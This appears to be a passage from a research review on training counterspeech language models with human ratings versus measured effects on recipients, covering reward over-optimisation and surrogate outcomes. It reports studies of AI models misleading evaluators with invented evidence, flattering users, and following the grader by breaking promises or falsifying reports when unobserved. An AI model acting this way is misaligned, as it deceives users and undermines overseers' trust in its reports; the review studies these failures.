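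In real studies, people's readiness to change could produce the same pattern. A smoker who already plans to quit may find any anti-smoking advert convincing and then quit, even if the adverts have no effect. Several studies fit this explanation. Smokers who had tried to quit before or who smoked less rated anti-smoking adverts as more effective, and nonsmokers tended to rate them higher than smokers did.

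Most people who rate counterspeech don't post hate themselves. Someone who already dislikes racism may well find an appeal to empathy moving. This matters in preference training only if these raters especially like some kinds of reply, which seems likely for replies that express their own values.

Outsiders can also give lower ratings. *Interpreting Perceived Effectiveness* describes an experiment in which 195 people judged messages promoting bowel cancer screening. People under 50, for whom the messages weren't intended, rated them too low. Ratings were biased upwards when people judged the effect on someone more abstract. A crowdworker who judges how "the author of the toxic post" would react is an outsider judging for a stranger, so both biases could apply. A developer therefore can't conclude from an average of four out of five that a reply works, or correct the average by subtracting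 a fixed amount.

The wording of the question may matter too. Tobacco researchers distinguish between asking people whether an advert is convincing, which asks them to judge the message, and asking whether it makes them want to quit, which asks them to report its effect on them. Answers to the second question should predict behaviour better, at least if people can tell how an advert affects them, but counterspeech researchers rarely ask questions of that kind.

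If ratings do indicate who is ready to change, counterspeakers could also use them to choose recipients rather than replies. A charity could ask people who have posted hate to rate a few replies, then focus on those who find the replies reasonable. The people willing to take part would probably be the easiest to persuade.

### Predictions by professionals and by language models

David Broockman and colleagues asked political practitioners to predict how well campaign messages would persuade the public, then tested the messages in large survey experiments. Despite their experience, the practitioners did barely better than chance and not meaningfully better than ordinary members of the public.

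Counterspeech professionals may know their audience better than campaign staff know voters, because they see the responses they get. But those responses may mislead them, because someone who replies to hate sees the angry response immediately and seldom learns what the person posted two weeks later. The campaign groups that favoured humour and warnings before the 2021 experiment had plenty of practice, but neither approach had a consistent effect in the experiment.

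Language models are trained on far more arguments than any campaigner has read, and a developer can use one to judge every reply. So far, how well they do depends on what researchers compare their judgments with. Ratings from Jones and colleagues' framework closely matched those of human raters, but Llama 3.1 poorly predicted how people who had posted hate would react to a reply.

A current model would very likely do better than Llama 3.1. It's hard to say how much better, because agreement with humans is much easier to test than the ability to predict effects. A good test would be to give a model pairs of messages from experiments that finished after its training data ended, and ask it which message had worked. The model couldn't have read the results, and its score wouldn't depend on what raters liked.

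A test of whether ratings predict the effects of counterspeech would have few comparisons to use, because only a handful of experiments have compared wordings and most of the differences they found could be chance. Empathy beat warnings on Twitter in 2021, but the reverse seemed to happen on X in 2024. A judge that always preferred empathy would get the first experiment right and the second wrong, which would not show whether it can predict effects. If the better wording depends on the platform and the year, a judge that sees only the text cannot do well.

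Cima and colleagues suggest training a model to predict the human ratings, possibly by using the automatic metrics that ran opposite to them. This would save money on raters, but the model would also reproduce their errors. Because individual raters agreed so little, it would mostly learn the crowd's broad preferences, such as its liking for a moderator's tone.

### Measuring attitudes instead of asking for a guess

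Researchers can test a message's effect without asking people to guess it or tracking their behaviour for weeks. They can randomly assign people to see different messages, then measure each group's attitudes. Because the participants never judge the messages, their taste in messages affects the results less.

*Persuasive Message Pretesting Using Non-Behavioral Outcomes* suggests that measuring attitudes or intentions is a good way to predict which version of a message will change behaviour more. It covers 317 studies of 22 ways of varying a message, and compares how much each variation changed attitudes, intentions and behaviour. When one version changed attitudes more than another, it generally had a very similar advantage in changing intentions and behaviour.

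This partly answers the objection that people promise more than they do, because any exaggeration seems to be about equal across messages.

Siegel and Badaan also found that the same message worked best in their survey and field experiments. In the survey, an appeal to national identity backfired, an effect that a rater who admired the appeal might have missed.

Attitude tests also have drawbacks. They need as many participants as a field experiment does to detect the same difference in standard deviations. Those participants would have to hold hostile views, or at least not already agree with the reply, and they would know they were in a study. But a survey company can find people with hostile attitudes more easily than a researcher can find thousands who have just posted hate, and nobody has to send an untested message to a stranger in public.

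## What happens when a model is optimised for ratings

Training on ratings pushes a model towards the replies that raters like most, which can exaggerate any flaw in their judgement. If ratings are only weakly linked to a reply's effect on the person who receives it, training might merely waste the developer's effort, or it might make the model's replies more harmful than before.

### Sending the best-rated of 16 replies

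The simplest way to optimise for ratings is best-of-n sampling. A model writes $n$ replies to a post, a judge rates them, and the developer sends the one with the highest rating. Suppose that the ratings $S$ and the effects $T$ both follow a standard normal distribution (a bell curve with mean 0 and SD 1), and that their correlation is $\rho$. A higher $T$ means a better effect, such as less later hate. Each reply's effect then has a part that follows its rating and a part, $Z$, that is unrelated to it:

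$$T = \rho\,S + \sqrt{1-\rho^2}\;Z$$

A judge who chooses by rating is as likely to pick a reply with a low $Z$ as one with a high $Z$, so that part averages out to zero. The expected effect of the chosen reply is therefore

$$\mathbb{E}[T_{\text{chosen}}] = \rho \times \mathbb{E}[\max(S_1,\dots,S_n)]$$

| Replies rated per post | Expected top rating | Expected effect if ρ = 0.1 | Expected effect if ρ = −0.1 |
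|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.03 | 0.10 | −0.10 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 0.18 | −0.18 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 0.32 | −0.32 |

Zero in this table is the effect of an average reply from the same model, not the effect of sending no reply.

The gains are also smaller than they look, because they are measured in units of the spread of effects among replies to the same post. Suppose this spread is only 0.05 SD of people's later hate. With a correlation of 0.1 between ratings and effects, sending the best-rated of 16 replies would reduce later hate by about 0.009 SD. In the 2021 experiment by Hangartner and colleagues, a reduction of that size would be one fewer xenophobic tweet over four weeks for every nine people. A researcher would need about 200,000 people in each group to detect it.

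In this model, a weak positive link between ratings and effects wastes effort but does no harm, however many replies the judge rates, while a negative link does harm that grows as more replies are rated. The evidence from health campaigns doesn't show which to expect. If the better-rated message works better 58% of the time, as in one of O'Keefe's summaries, the correlation in this model is about 0.25 and choosing the best-rated of 16 replies gains 0.44. His other summary, an average correlation of −0.05, would mean a loss of 0.09.

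### How a mostly accurate judge can do harm

A positive link between rating and effect is harmless here because the expected effect rises linearly with the rating. Gao, Schulman and Hilton prove a version of this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). If a score is the sum of the true value and independent noise, both normally distributed, a higher score always means a higher expected true value. When the noise has the same variance as the true value, each extra point of score raises the expected true value by half a point.

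Real judges can break this pattern at the top of the scale. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with three possible outputs:

| Output | How often the model writes it | True quality | Judge's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 49% | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| Mediocre | 49% | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| Bad | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 |

In counterspeech, the rare bad output might be a reply with an impressive but invented statistic. The judge looks excellent in ordinary use because its scores have a 0.88 correlation with quality. If the developer sends the highest-scored of four outputs, average quality rises from 0.74 to 0.84, mostly because good outputs score higher than mediocre ones. With 16 outputs, average quality falls to 0.76, and from 19 onwards it is lower than with a random choice. With 64 outputs, a bad one scores highest 73% of the time and average quality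 falls to 0.54.

Optimising for a judge's ratings can therefore do harm when the correlation is 0.88, even if it does none when the correlation is 0.1. The outcome depends on whether the judge is still right about the highest-scoring replies, and a correlation across ordinary replies is weak evidence of that.

*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) offers a rough formula for when choosing among more outputs starts to backfire. Suppose that good replies have a higher average score than bad ones ($\mu_g > \mu_b$), but that the scores of bad replies vary more ($\sigma_b > \sigma_g$). The best-scored bad reply catches up with the best-scored good one at about

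$$n^{\star} = \exp\left(\frac{(\mu_g - \mu_b)^2}{2(\sigma_b - \sigma_g)^2}\right)$$

If good replies lead by one point on average and the two standard deviations are 1 and 1.5, this happens at about seven replies. If they lead by two points, it takes about 3,000 replies. A modest improvement in the judge can therefore make much heavier optimisation safe.

Some errors in a judge do harm as soon as a model is optimised against it. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) compares two invented judges. One overrates rare, poor outputs, and under best-of-n the true reward rises from 0.31 to about 0.68 before falling towards 0.10. The other overrates an output that the model already writes often, and the true reward falls as soon as selection begins. The crowdworkers' preference for a moderator's tone could be an error of the second kind, since chat models often use that tone, but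 nobody has shown that it makes replies less effective.

The damage depends on how often a judge makes extreme errors. As these errors become more common relative to real differences in quality, further optimisation becomes useless and then harmful, according to *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025). *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) shows that, for a broad class of scores, best-of-n sampling avoids the most severe failures possible under reinforcement learning with a penalty for straying from the starting model.

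Optimising for ratings can also harm people whose reactions nobody measured. Suppose that ratings have a correlation of 0.1 with a reply's effect on the hateful post's author, but −0.3 with its effect on members of the group under attack, because raters like replies that sympathise with the author. Sending the best-rated of 16 replies would then gain 0.18 in the effect on the author and lose 0.53 in the effect on the group, but a developer who measured only the author's behaviour would conclude that the model had succeeded.

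### Over-optimisation in language models

Gao and colleagues tested how far a developer can optimise before the results get worse. Human ratings were too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers trained smaller reward models to predict its labels. They then optimised answers for the smaller models' scores and checked the results with the larger model.

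The large model's score first rose and then fell, while the small models' scores kept rising. This is reward over-optimisation. For best-of-n sampling, the large model's score $R$ closely followed

$$R = d\,(\alpha - \beta d)$$

where $d$ measures how far the chosen answers have moved from what the model would normally write, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the small reward model. The score peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and is back where it started at twice that distance. Because $d$ grows very slowly with $n$, the decline can be gradual. If the peak came at the best of 16 answers, the gain would not disappear until about the best of 4,000. Reinforcement learning moved the model much further from its starting point than best-of-n sampling did, so a developer who uses it has more need to know where the peak is.

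*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) uses GPT-4 as the judge and finds that direct preference optimisation (DPO) and similar methods also over-optimise, even though they have no separate reward model to exploit. Correcting for answer length did not fix this and may have made it worse.

More ratings help, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, ran a similar experiment with a 70-billion-parameter judge and up to 300,000 comparisons. The achievable gain grew roughly with

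$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\,K\}}$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is how far the developer lets the model move from its starting point. To raise the ceiling by about 41%, a developer has to square the number of comparisons, for example from the 396 English pairs in the Northeastern dataset to about 157,000. Letting the model move further than $\log M$ supports brings no more benefit and risks over-optimisation.

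In all these experiments, the "true" score is another model's judgement. They show what happens when a reward model's predictions differ from its judges' ratings, a gap that collecting more ratings narrows. Counterspeech also has a gap between what judges like and what recipients do, which more ratings from the same judges would not narrow.

*Whether or Where?* (2026) proposes an audit in which a developer ranks candidate outputs by score and checks whether their true usefulness still rises with rank near the top. An answer key is enough to check this for mathematics problems, but counterspeech would require a field experiment that includes the highest-rated replies.

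### Evaluators who approved more wrong answers

The experiments below measured different things, and none concerns counterspeech. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measured whether people could tell right answers from wrong ones. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) mostly measured what people said they intended to do. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) measured models' behaviour, and Liang and colleagues measured people's choices in a simulated shop.

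Wen and colleagues used two tasks with known answers. In one, a 7-billion-parameter model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. In the other, a model of the same size wrote computer programs. They trained the question-answering model with reinforcement learning on two reward models, one built from general chat preferences and one from people's judgements of similar arguments. They rewarded the programming model for passing the two simplest tests, which imitated how people had checked programs in a pilot study.

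They then had 35 experienced readers and 10 programming students judge answers the model gave before and after training. The evaluators had three minutes for each question or ten for each program, and earned more if they judged correctly.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Wrong answers approved before training | Wrong answers approved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general chat preferences | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
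| Questions, judgements of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

After training, the models' answers were correct hardly more often than before. In the second row, evaluators were wrong 58.5% of the time, more often than if they had tossed a coin. They spent at least as long on the trained models' answers, so they had not become lazier.

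The trained model argued more consistently for wrong answers and invented more convincing evidence. One evaluator accepted an answer because "statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct", but the model had made up the statistics. Raters of counterspeech often judge factual rebuttals with little time to check them, so a model trained on their approval could learn to write false rebuttals that look well sourced.

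When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness instead, the models gave more correct answers, and their wrong answers misled people far less often. The harm therefore seems to come from the reward rather than from reinforcement learning itself. The models were small by today's standards, and the study did not examine the evaluators' later behaviour.

### Flattery that people rate highly

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to flatter people or agree with them too readily. Cheng and colleagues found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. They then ran three experiments on how such replies affect the people who get them.

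In the most realistic of the three experiments, 800 people each recalled a real conflict with someone and discussed it for eight rounds with a chatbot, which was randomly assigned to endorse their actions or disapprove of them. On seven-point scales, those with the flattering chatbot rated its replies 0.46 points higher for quality. They were also 1.03 points more convinced that they had been right, and 0.49 points less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. In the other two experiments, 1,605 people imagined themselves in a conflict and read a single reply. Flattering replies reduced their willingness to repair the relationship by 28% and 21%.

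This is good evidence of a negative link between ratings and effects, and it compares kinds of message, as a developer needs to. In the simple model above, optimising for ratings does harm from the first step when the link is negative. But Cheng and colleagues did not train a model on the ratings, so they didn't observe that harm directly. They also had no neutral reply to compare with, partly because people tended to read neutral replies as agreement. Some of the difference may therefore come from disapproval making people more willing to apologise.

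Most of the outcomes were stated intentions. The closest measure of behaviour came from an exploratory analysis of letters that participants wrote to the other person. Of those who got disapproving replies, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who got flattering ones. Writing a letter for a researcher is easier than apologising in person.

One of the experiments also varied what people were told about who wrote the replies. Participants rated the same replies higher when they thought a human had written them, but the supposed source made no detectable difference to how right they felt or how willing they were to repair things.

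The raters in these experiments were the recipients, so asking people who post hate to rate counterspeech might not fix the ratings. These people would presumably give high ratings to replies that sympathise with their grievances, and a model trained on those ratings might learn to agree with them.

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then one of the models used in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later. The company explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the influence of the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

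The usual tests didn't reveal the problem. Automatic evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision. OpenAI's account is an early assessment of several changes made at once, so it can't show how much the thumbs-up ratings contributed. OpenAI also didn't publish any measure of how users' behaviour changed. The episode is still evidence that a developer with large amounts of feedback can mistake users' approval for benefit to them.

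### Models that follow the grader

Training on a judge's scores may also teach a model to predict which replies the judge will score highly and write those. Such a model would write good replies only as long as the judge rewarded them. Ordinary tests can't easily detect this, because the model behaves well whenever the judge rewards the replies the developer wants.

Højmark and colleagues found a way to separate following the grader (the automatic process that scores a model's work) from following users. They took four versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one reinforcement-learning run without safety training, and trained copies of each on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. For one copy, the documents said that the grader preferred one coding style and users preferred another. For a second copy, the preferences were swapped. A model that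 follows the grader will change its style in one direction between the two copies, and a model that follows users will change it in the other.

Later versions followed the grader more, on average, across 14 coding tests. The increase was clear on two of the four main tests, but smaller and less certain on the other two. When the documents described a conflict between two other authorities, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, the results changed much less during training.

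The researchers also tested honesty by requiring a model to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, which then turned out to be necessary for its task.

| Stage of training | Broke the promise when the grader supposedly rewarded finishing the task | Broke the promise when the grader supposedly rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

Anyone who tested the late model under the second condition would have thought it more honest than the early one. A similar pattern appeared when the models could falsify a report. These results are strong evidence that the late model's honesty depended on what it had learned about the grader, but they come from a single training run.

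The run focused on capabilities such as coding, so the result may not carry over to a model trained on ratings of short replies. If it does, a counterspeech model might avoid invented identities during evaluation and use them when the context suggested that nobody was checking. Training on predicted outcomes would pose the same risk, because an outcome classifier is also a grader.

### Rating replies in hindsight

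One proposed remedy is hindsight training, which Liang and colleagues tested on shopping chatbots. Customers rate the advice only after they see a simulated outcome.

They explain that a customer who rates advice immediately has to guess how the purchase will turn out, and the chatbot's own words influence that guess. Optimising for these ratings therefore rewards a chatbot for making customers too optimistic. Hindsight training removes this incentive because the simulator that supplies the outcome has no access to the conversation. The method should work even if the simulator makes some mistakes, since the chatbot's words don't influence them.

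In simulations, training a shopping chatbot on immediate ratings steadily raised satisfaction while customers' real benefit fell below zero. Training on hindsight ratings raised both. The pattern was similar for chatbots that recommended restaurants or courses. Among the 200 people who later tried the shopping chatbots, immediate ratings clearly correlated with real benefit for the chatbot trained on hindsight ratings, but there was no detectable correlation for the one trained on immediate ratings (p = 0.47). Optimising for immediate ratings may therefore have damaged the link with real benefit that made those ratings useful.

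Hindsight training also improved results on tasks outside shopping. On a set of tests for invented facts, the average score rose from 0.44 to 0.50, compared with 0.43 after training on immediate ratings.

Preference training can therefore improve what happens to people afterwards. The chatbot trained in hindsight learned from pairwise preferences, using the same kinds of algorithm as the one trained on immediate ratings. AdLlama, which raised click rates on Facebook adverts, also learned from pairwise preferences. In both cases, the preferences reflected outcomes rather than ordinary raters' approval, though the chatbot's outcomes were simulated and the adverts' were real.

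Hindsight training would lose its main protection if it were used for counterspeech, because a simulator has to read a reply to predict how people will react. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that their simple simulations may miss longer chains of cause and effect, such as when a reply draws an angry answer today but leads to fewer hateful posts next month.

Developers could instead show raters what real recipients did after similar replies in a field experiment. A reply can't influence a result that researchers have already recorded. But one person's later posts depend mostly on things other than the reply, so raters would need to see averages over many recipients. Collecting those averages requires the large experiments that ratings were supposed to replace.

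## Choosing a target when ratings and effects disagree

Counterspeech experiments record several outcomes, and the same reply can improve one and worsen another, so even a developer with plenty of experimental results would have to decide which effect to train on.

In the experiment by Bär and colleagues, people who got a tailored empathetic reply posted less hate but became more toxic than people who got no reply. Neither difference was statistically significant, but both could be real. The experiment counted hateful posts with a hate-speech classifier but measured toxicity with Perspective, which also gives high scores to rudeness that has nothing to do with any group. Someone might stop attacking Muslims and start swearing at their critics. A developer who wanted less hate would consider that reply a success, while one who wanted civil conversation would consider it a failure.

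### How outcomes can mislead

People may delete a post because they regret it, or because a stranger embarrassed them in front of their followers. Gennaro and colleagues leave open whether their messages changed private attitudes or only made people less willing to express hostility in public. The people under attack may welcome less public hostility either way. A developer who wants a lasting change of mind would have to measure attitudes too, preferably in a survey that people don't connect with the reply.

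Some outcomes also overlap. Gennaro and colleagues counted deleted tweets as having no likes, so a developer who combined deletions and likes into one score would count some successes twice.

Another problem is that when people post less, their number of hateful posts can fall while the share rises. Someone who goes from 10 hateful posts out of 100 to 8 out of 60 has written 20% fewer hateful posts, but the share has risen from 10% to 13%. In the experiment by Gennaro and colleagues, 46 people posted nothing in the four weeks after the reply. They have no share of xenophobic tweets, so that measure excludes them, but in a count of xenophobic tweets they score zero, the best possible result.

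Classifier errors usually make a real effect look smaller, but only if the classifier is equally accurate in the treated and control groups. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (2026) gives an example in which a judge model compares two versions of an AI system. The new version passes 65% of tasks, two percentage points more than the old one. If the judge is three points less likely to recognise a pass by the new version, the measured pass rate is 0.25 points lower for the new version than for the old one. Testing more tasks doesn't correct this, because the judge's bias stays the same.

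A reply could lower measured hate without reducing actual hate if it led people to replace slurs with coded terms. Suppose that 10% of posts are hateful in both groups, but the classifier catches 80% of them in the control group and, because of the coded terms, only 70% in the treated group. Measured hate is then 8% in the control group and 7% in the treated group, an apparent reduction of an eighth, although the true rate is the same. The measure that Gennaro and colleagues used is open to this error because it counts a tweet only if it contains a listed word. Researchers can check for the error by hand-labelling a random sample of posts from each group, without telling the labellers who got a reply. The check matters more if a developer trains on the outcome, because training would favour any reply that made hate harder to detect.

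### What bystanders do after a bot replies

A reply to a hateful post may affect people other than the post's author. In *Echoes of Norms*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues tested a bot called Civilbot on 52 young people in China who opposed hate speech but rarely challenged it. Each participant read eight hateful posts on an imitation of the question-and-answer site Zhihu, and each post was followed by a reply GPT-5 wrote. The replies were questions or statements, had a positive or negative tone, and appealed to reason or emotion.

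Participants rated the replies. Before and after each one, they also reported how confident they felt about countering hate and how willing they were to join the discussion. The table shows the p-value for each feature of the replies.

| Feature of the reply | Perceived quality | Acceptance | Change in confidence and willingness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reason or emotion | <0.001 | <0.001 | 0.453 |
| Question or statement | 0.003 | 0.023 | 0.915 |
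| Positive or negative tone | 0.104 | 0.576 | 0.198 |

Participants clearly preferred replies that appealed to reason, but those replies had no detectable advantage in making participants more willing to speak up. Few counterspeech studies collect ratings and another outcome for the same replies, so this is useful evidence that ratings and effects can differ. The evidence is limited because an experiment with 52 people could miss a small difference and stated willingness isn't behaviour. The study also had no comparison group that read the hateful posts without a reply.

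The interviews suggest why ratings and people's willingness to reply might diverge. A good reply gave some people an argument they could use, but others felt that Civilbot had spoken for them and that they could just press "like". A poor reply discouraged some participants, who doubted they could do better, and provoked others into correcting it. Training a bot to write better replies could therefore lead fewer people to answer hateful posts themselves. Whether that is a loss depends on whose objection a hateful poster cares about more, a bot's or a person's.

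There is much less evidence about how replies affect members of the group under attack. Wang and colleagues cite research showing that exposure to hate motivates some people to keep writing counterspeech, and that people who share an identity with the targets are more likely to take part. Those studies help explain why people reply, but they don't measure how a target feels after reading someone else's reply. A developer who trained a model only on the available outcomes would give the targets' interests no weight.

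### Why experiments can't label every training pair

Even after choosing an outcome, a developer couldn't run a separate experiment for every pair of replies. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between deletion rates $p_1$ and $p_2$ at the 5% significance level, a researcher needs roughly this many people in each group:

$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

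The table applies this to deletion rates from two of the field experiments.

| Comparison | Deletion rates | People needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| Perspective message or no reply (Gennaro and colleagues) | 8.7% and 5.1% | 770 |
| Perspective message or disapproval (Gennaro and colleagues) | 8.7% and 6.6% | 2,500 |
| Generic warning or no reply (Bär and colleagues) | 7.72% and 7.13% | 31,000 |

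Bär and colleagues recruited about 400 people a week. At that pace, the comparison in the last row would take three years. Comparing perspective messages with disapproval is closer to what preference training needs, because both options are replies. That comparison would take about three months and produce one label comparing two broad kinds of message.

Labeling each pair by what individual recipients did, instead of using averages, would be impractical. Anyone who got a second reply to a post would already have read the first, so the developer would have to compare different people who had written different posts. If the developer picked one recipient of a perspective message and one recipient of a disapproval message at random, the rates in the table imply an 86% chance that both kept their post or both deleted it, which gives no label. In the remaining cases, the label would favor the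 perspective message only 57% of the time. Training can work with labels that noisy if there are millions of them, but nobody could recruit millions of people who had just posted hate.

### When a rating can stand in for an effect

Medical researchers have the same problem when a trial would take years to show whether a drug saves lives. They often measure a surrogate outcome instead, such as the size of a tumour. *Carotid intimal-media thickness as a surrogate for cardiovascular disease events* sets out four criteria for a valid surrogate, which the statistician Ross Prentice proposed in 1989. The treatment must affect both the surrogate and the true outcome, and the true outcome must depend on the surrogate. The hardest criterion to meet is that the surrogate accounts for the treatment's whole effect:

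$$W \perp Y \mid S$$

Here $W$ is the treatment, $Y$ the true outcome and $S$ the surrogate. The formula means that once researchers know someone's surrogate result, also knowing which treatment that person got would not help them predict the outcome.

A crowdworker's rating is an odd surrogate because it describes the reply rather than the person who posted hate, who never sees the rating. For ratings to meet Prentice's last criterion, all replies with the same rating would need to have the same effect on similar people. If raters gave four out of five to both a link to tax figures and a reminder that relatives are reading, the two replies would have to reduce hate equally, which is very unlikely to be exactly true. *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial protocols (SPIRIT-Surrogate)*, a guideline for planning medical trials, describes Prentice's criteria as conceptually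 important but of limited use in practice.

Recipients' own early behaviour is a more promising surrogate. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, show how to combine several short-term outcomes into one prediction of a long-term outcome. For counterspeech, a researcher would first need records of many people's short-term and long-term behaviour. These records needn't include any experiment. The researcher would use them to estimate

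$$\mu(s,x) = \mathbb{E}\big[\,Y \mid S=s,\;X=x\,\big]$$

which is the average later hate among people with short-term behaviour $s$ and background $x$. The researcher would then calculate this index for everyone in a short experiment and compare the average for those who got a reply with the average for those who didn't.

Suppose the records show that people who delete a post write two fewer hateful posts over the next six months, and that people who send a hostile answer write one more. In the experiment, a reply raises deletions by 4 percentage points and hostile answers by 10. The predicted effect is

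$$0.04 \times (-2) + 0.10 \times 1 = +0.02$$

so the reply is expected to increase later hate very slightly, despite the extra deletions. The index gives each short-term outcome a weight based on how well it predicts the long-term one, which is better than letting a developer choose whichever outcome looks best. It can't settle how much a target's comfort should count against the author's later behaviour, because that is a question about values.

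The method needs three assumptions. Assignment in the experiment must be random, or as good as random once researchers adjust for people's backgrounds. The short-term outcomes must meet Prentice's last criterion. They must also predict later hate in the same way in both datasets. Athey and colleagues point out that researchers can test the Prentice criterion only if they observe the treatment, the surrogates and the long-term outcome for the same people.

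Athey and colleagues had long-term results for a job-training programme in California. They hid the results from Riverside and tried to recover them from Riverside's early results and the records of three other locations. Six quarters of employment data were enough to estimate the programme's effect on average employment over nine years, with a standard error 35% smaller than that of the estimate from the actual long-term results. They suggest building a library of surrogates, early measures that can stand in for long-term ones, that have passed tests like this. Counterspeech researchers could contribute little to such a library, because the experiments on Twitter followed people for two months at most.

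### When a surrogate points the wrong way

A surrogate that predicts the outcome well can still lead to the wrong conclusion about a treatment. *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* (Shafie Khorassani, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) describes a drug that reduced irregular heart rhythms, which are associated with cardiac deaths. The drug won approval, but in later trials it increased the risk of cardiac death, an example of what statisticians call the surrogate paradox.

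Shafie Khorassani and colleagues list three ways it can arise, and each has a plausible equivalent in counterspeech:

- The treatment may also act by another route. A reply might shame someone into politeness in the thread, while resentment leads them to post more hate elsewhere.
- A hidden cause may affect both outcomes. People in a good mood might answer politely and post less hate that week, even if making someone politer has no effect on what they post.
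- The treatment may help one set of people on the surrogate and harm another set on the true outcome. Suppose a reply makes 90 occasional posters answer more politely but doesn't change their later posts, while 10 frequent posters answer as before and then write five more hateful posts each. Average politeness rises, and so does later hate, by half a post per person.

The risk also exists outside medicine. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) describes how a change to an online platform could raise short-term engagement but lower the number of users who stay. *A Distributionally Robust Framework for Safe and Generalizable Utilization of Surrogate Markers* (2026) reviews the theory, including a 2013 result by VanderWeele that a positive association between surrogate and outcome doesn't guarantee that a treatment will move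 both in the same direction.

The best protection is to check across many experiments whether the surrogate, in this case the rating, favours the replies with better effects. Even then, Shafie Khorassani and colleagues show that a strong correlation leaves some risk of error when effects are small. Suppose the differences in rating and effect between pairs of replies follow normal distributions centred on zero, with a correlation of 0.9. The better-rated reply would still have the worse effect in 14% of pairs.

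Technology companies already use their archives of experiments in this way. *Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments* (2023) shows how to find the short-term measures whose effects best track effects on a long-term outcome. *Blending Proxy Metrics with a North Star* (2026) deals with experiments that measure both but are too small to give a clear answer on the outcome that matters. It recommends judging each option by

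$$a\,\hat P + (1-a)\,\hat Y$$

where $\hat P$ is the estimated effect on the proxy and $\hat Y$ is the estimated effect on the true outcome. The weight $a$ should be larger when true effects on the two moved together more closely in past experiments. A developer could use a difference in ratings as $\hat P$ and a difference in later hate as $\hat Y$. But nobody can estimate $a$ for counterspeech yet, because that requires many experiments on replies that people have also rated.

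A developer would also have to repeat the check after training, because a surrogate can be valid for one intervention and fail for another. Ratings might track effects among messages that charities wrote but not among replies from a model optimised for ratings. Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, propose adjusting a judge's cheap scores to match a small sample of expensive ones, then testing the adjustment separately for each new system. With expensive scores for only 5% of 4,961 prompts, they ranked pairs of systems correctly 99% of the time, and their test caught an adversarial system. But 5% is only about 250 prompts, and a field experiment with 250 recipients per group couldn't reliably detect even the rise in deletions from 5.1% to 8.7%, because one person's behaviour is such weak evidence about the reply they got.

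### Four ways to set the target

**Train on ratings alone.** The developer runs DPO on raters' choices between pairs of replies. Nobody observes a recipient at any stage.

A developer can train a model on effects alone. The developer sends varied replies at random to people who post hate, records what those people do next, and fits a second model to predict the outcome of any reply. The developer then trains the reply-writing model to favour replies with better predicted outcomes, and runs another experiment with its new replies to check whether the predictions still hold.

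A developer can **maximise the effect within limits** by first writing down minimum standards. For example, every factual claim must have a source, and no reply may insult anyone or claim an identity that the model doesn't have. Raters or automatic checks remove replies that fail. The developer estimates effects only among the remaining replies, trains on those estimates and applies the same checks to every reply before sending it.

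The developer can train a model on raters' choices as usual, then test it in the field by randomly assigning people to get its replies or no reply, and release it only if it passes. This takes one experiment per model rather than one per pair of replies, but the developer can use the experiment only to reject a model, not to teach it to write more effective replies.

A developer could also combine ratings and effects in a weighted score. Cheng, Ofek and Yoganarasimhan (2025), in *Balancing Engagement and Polarization*, tried a two-objective version of DPO on 13,508 articles from *The New York Times*. They had GPT-4o-mini score each article for engagement and political polarisation, and checked the scores against human ratings of about 1,000 articles. More engaging articles tended to be more polarising. When they used ordinary DPO to train Llama 3 to write more engaging versions, polarisation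 rose too.

For the two-objective version, they trained a separate reward model on comparisons of polarisation and added its scores to the DPO loss. Applied to counterspeech, let $w$ be the weight on raters' preferences and $e(y)$ the estimated benefit of reply $y$. In the notation used earlier for DPO, the loss becomes

$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\frac{s(y_w)-s(y_l)-(1-w)\big(e(y_w)-e(y_l)\big)}{w}\right)\right]$$

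With $w=1$, this is ordinary DPO. With a smaller $w$, the formula subtracts the part of the score gap that comes from the replies' effects, and raters' choices determine the rest. The rated pairs and the estimates of benefit can therefore come from different data, which suits counterspeech because it has many ratings but few experiments.

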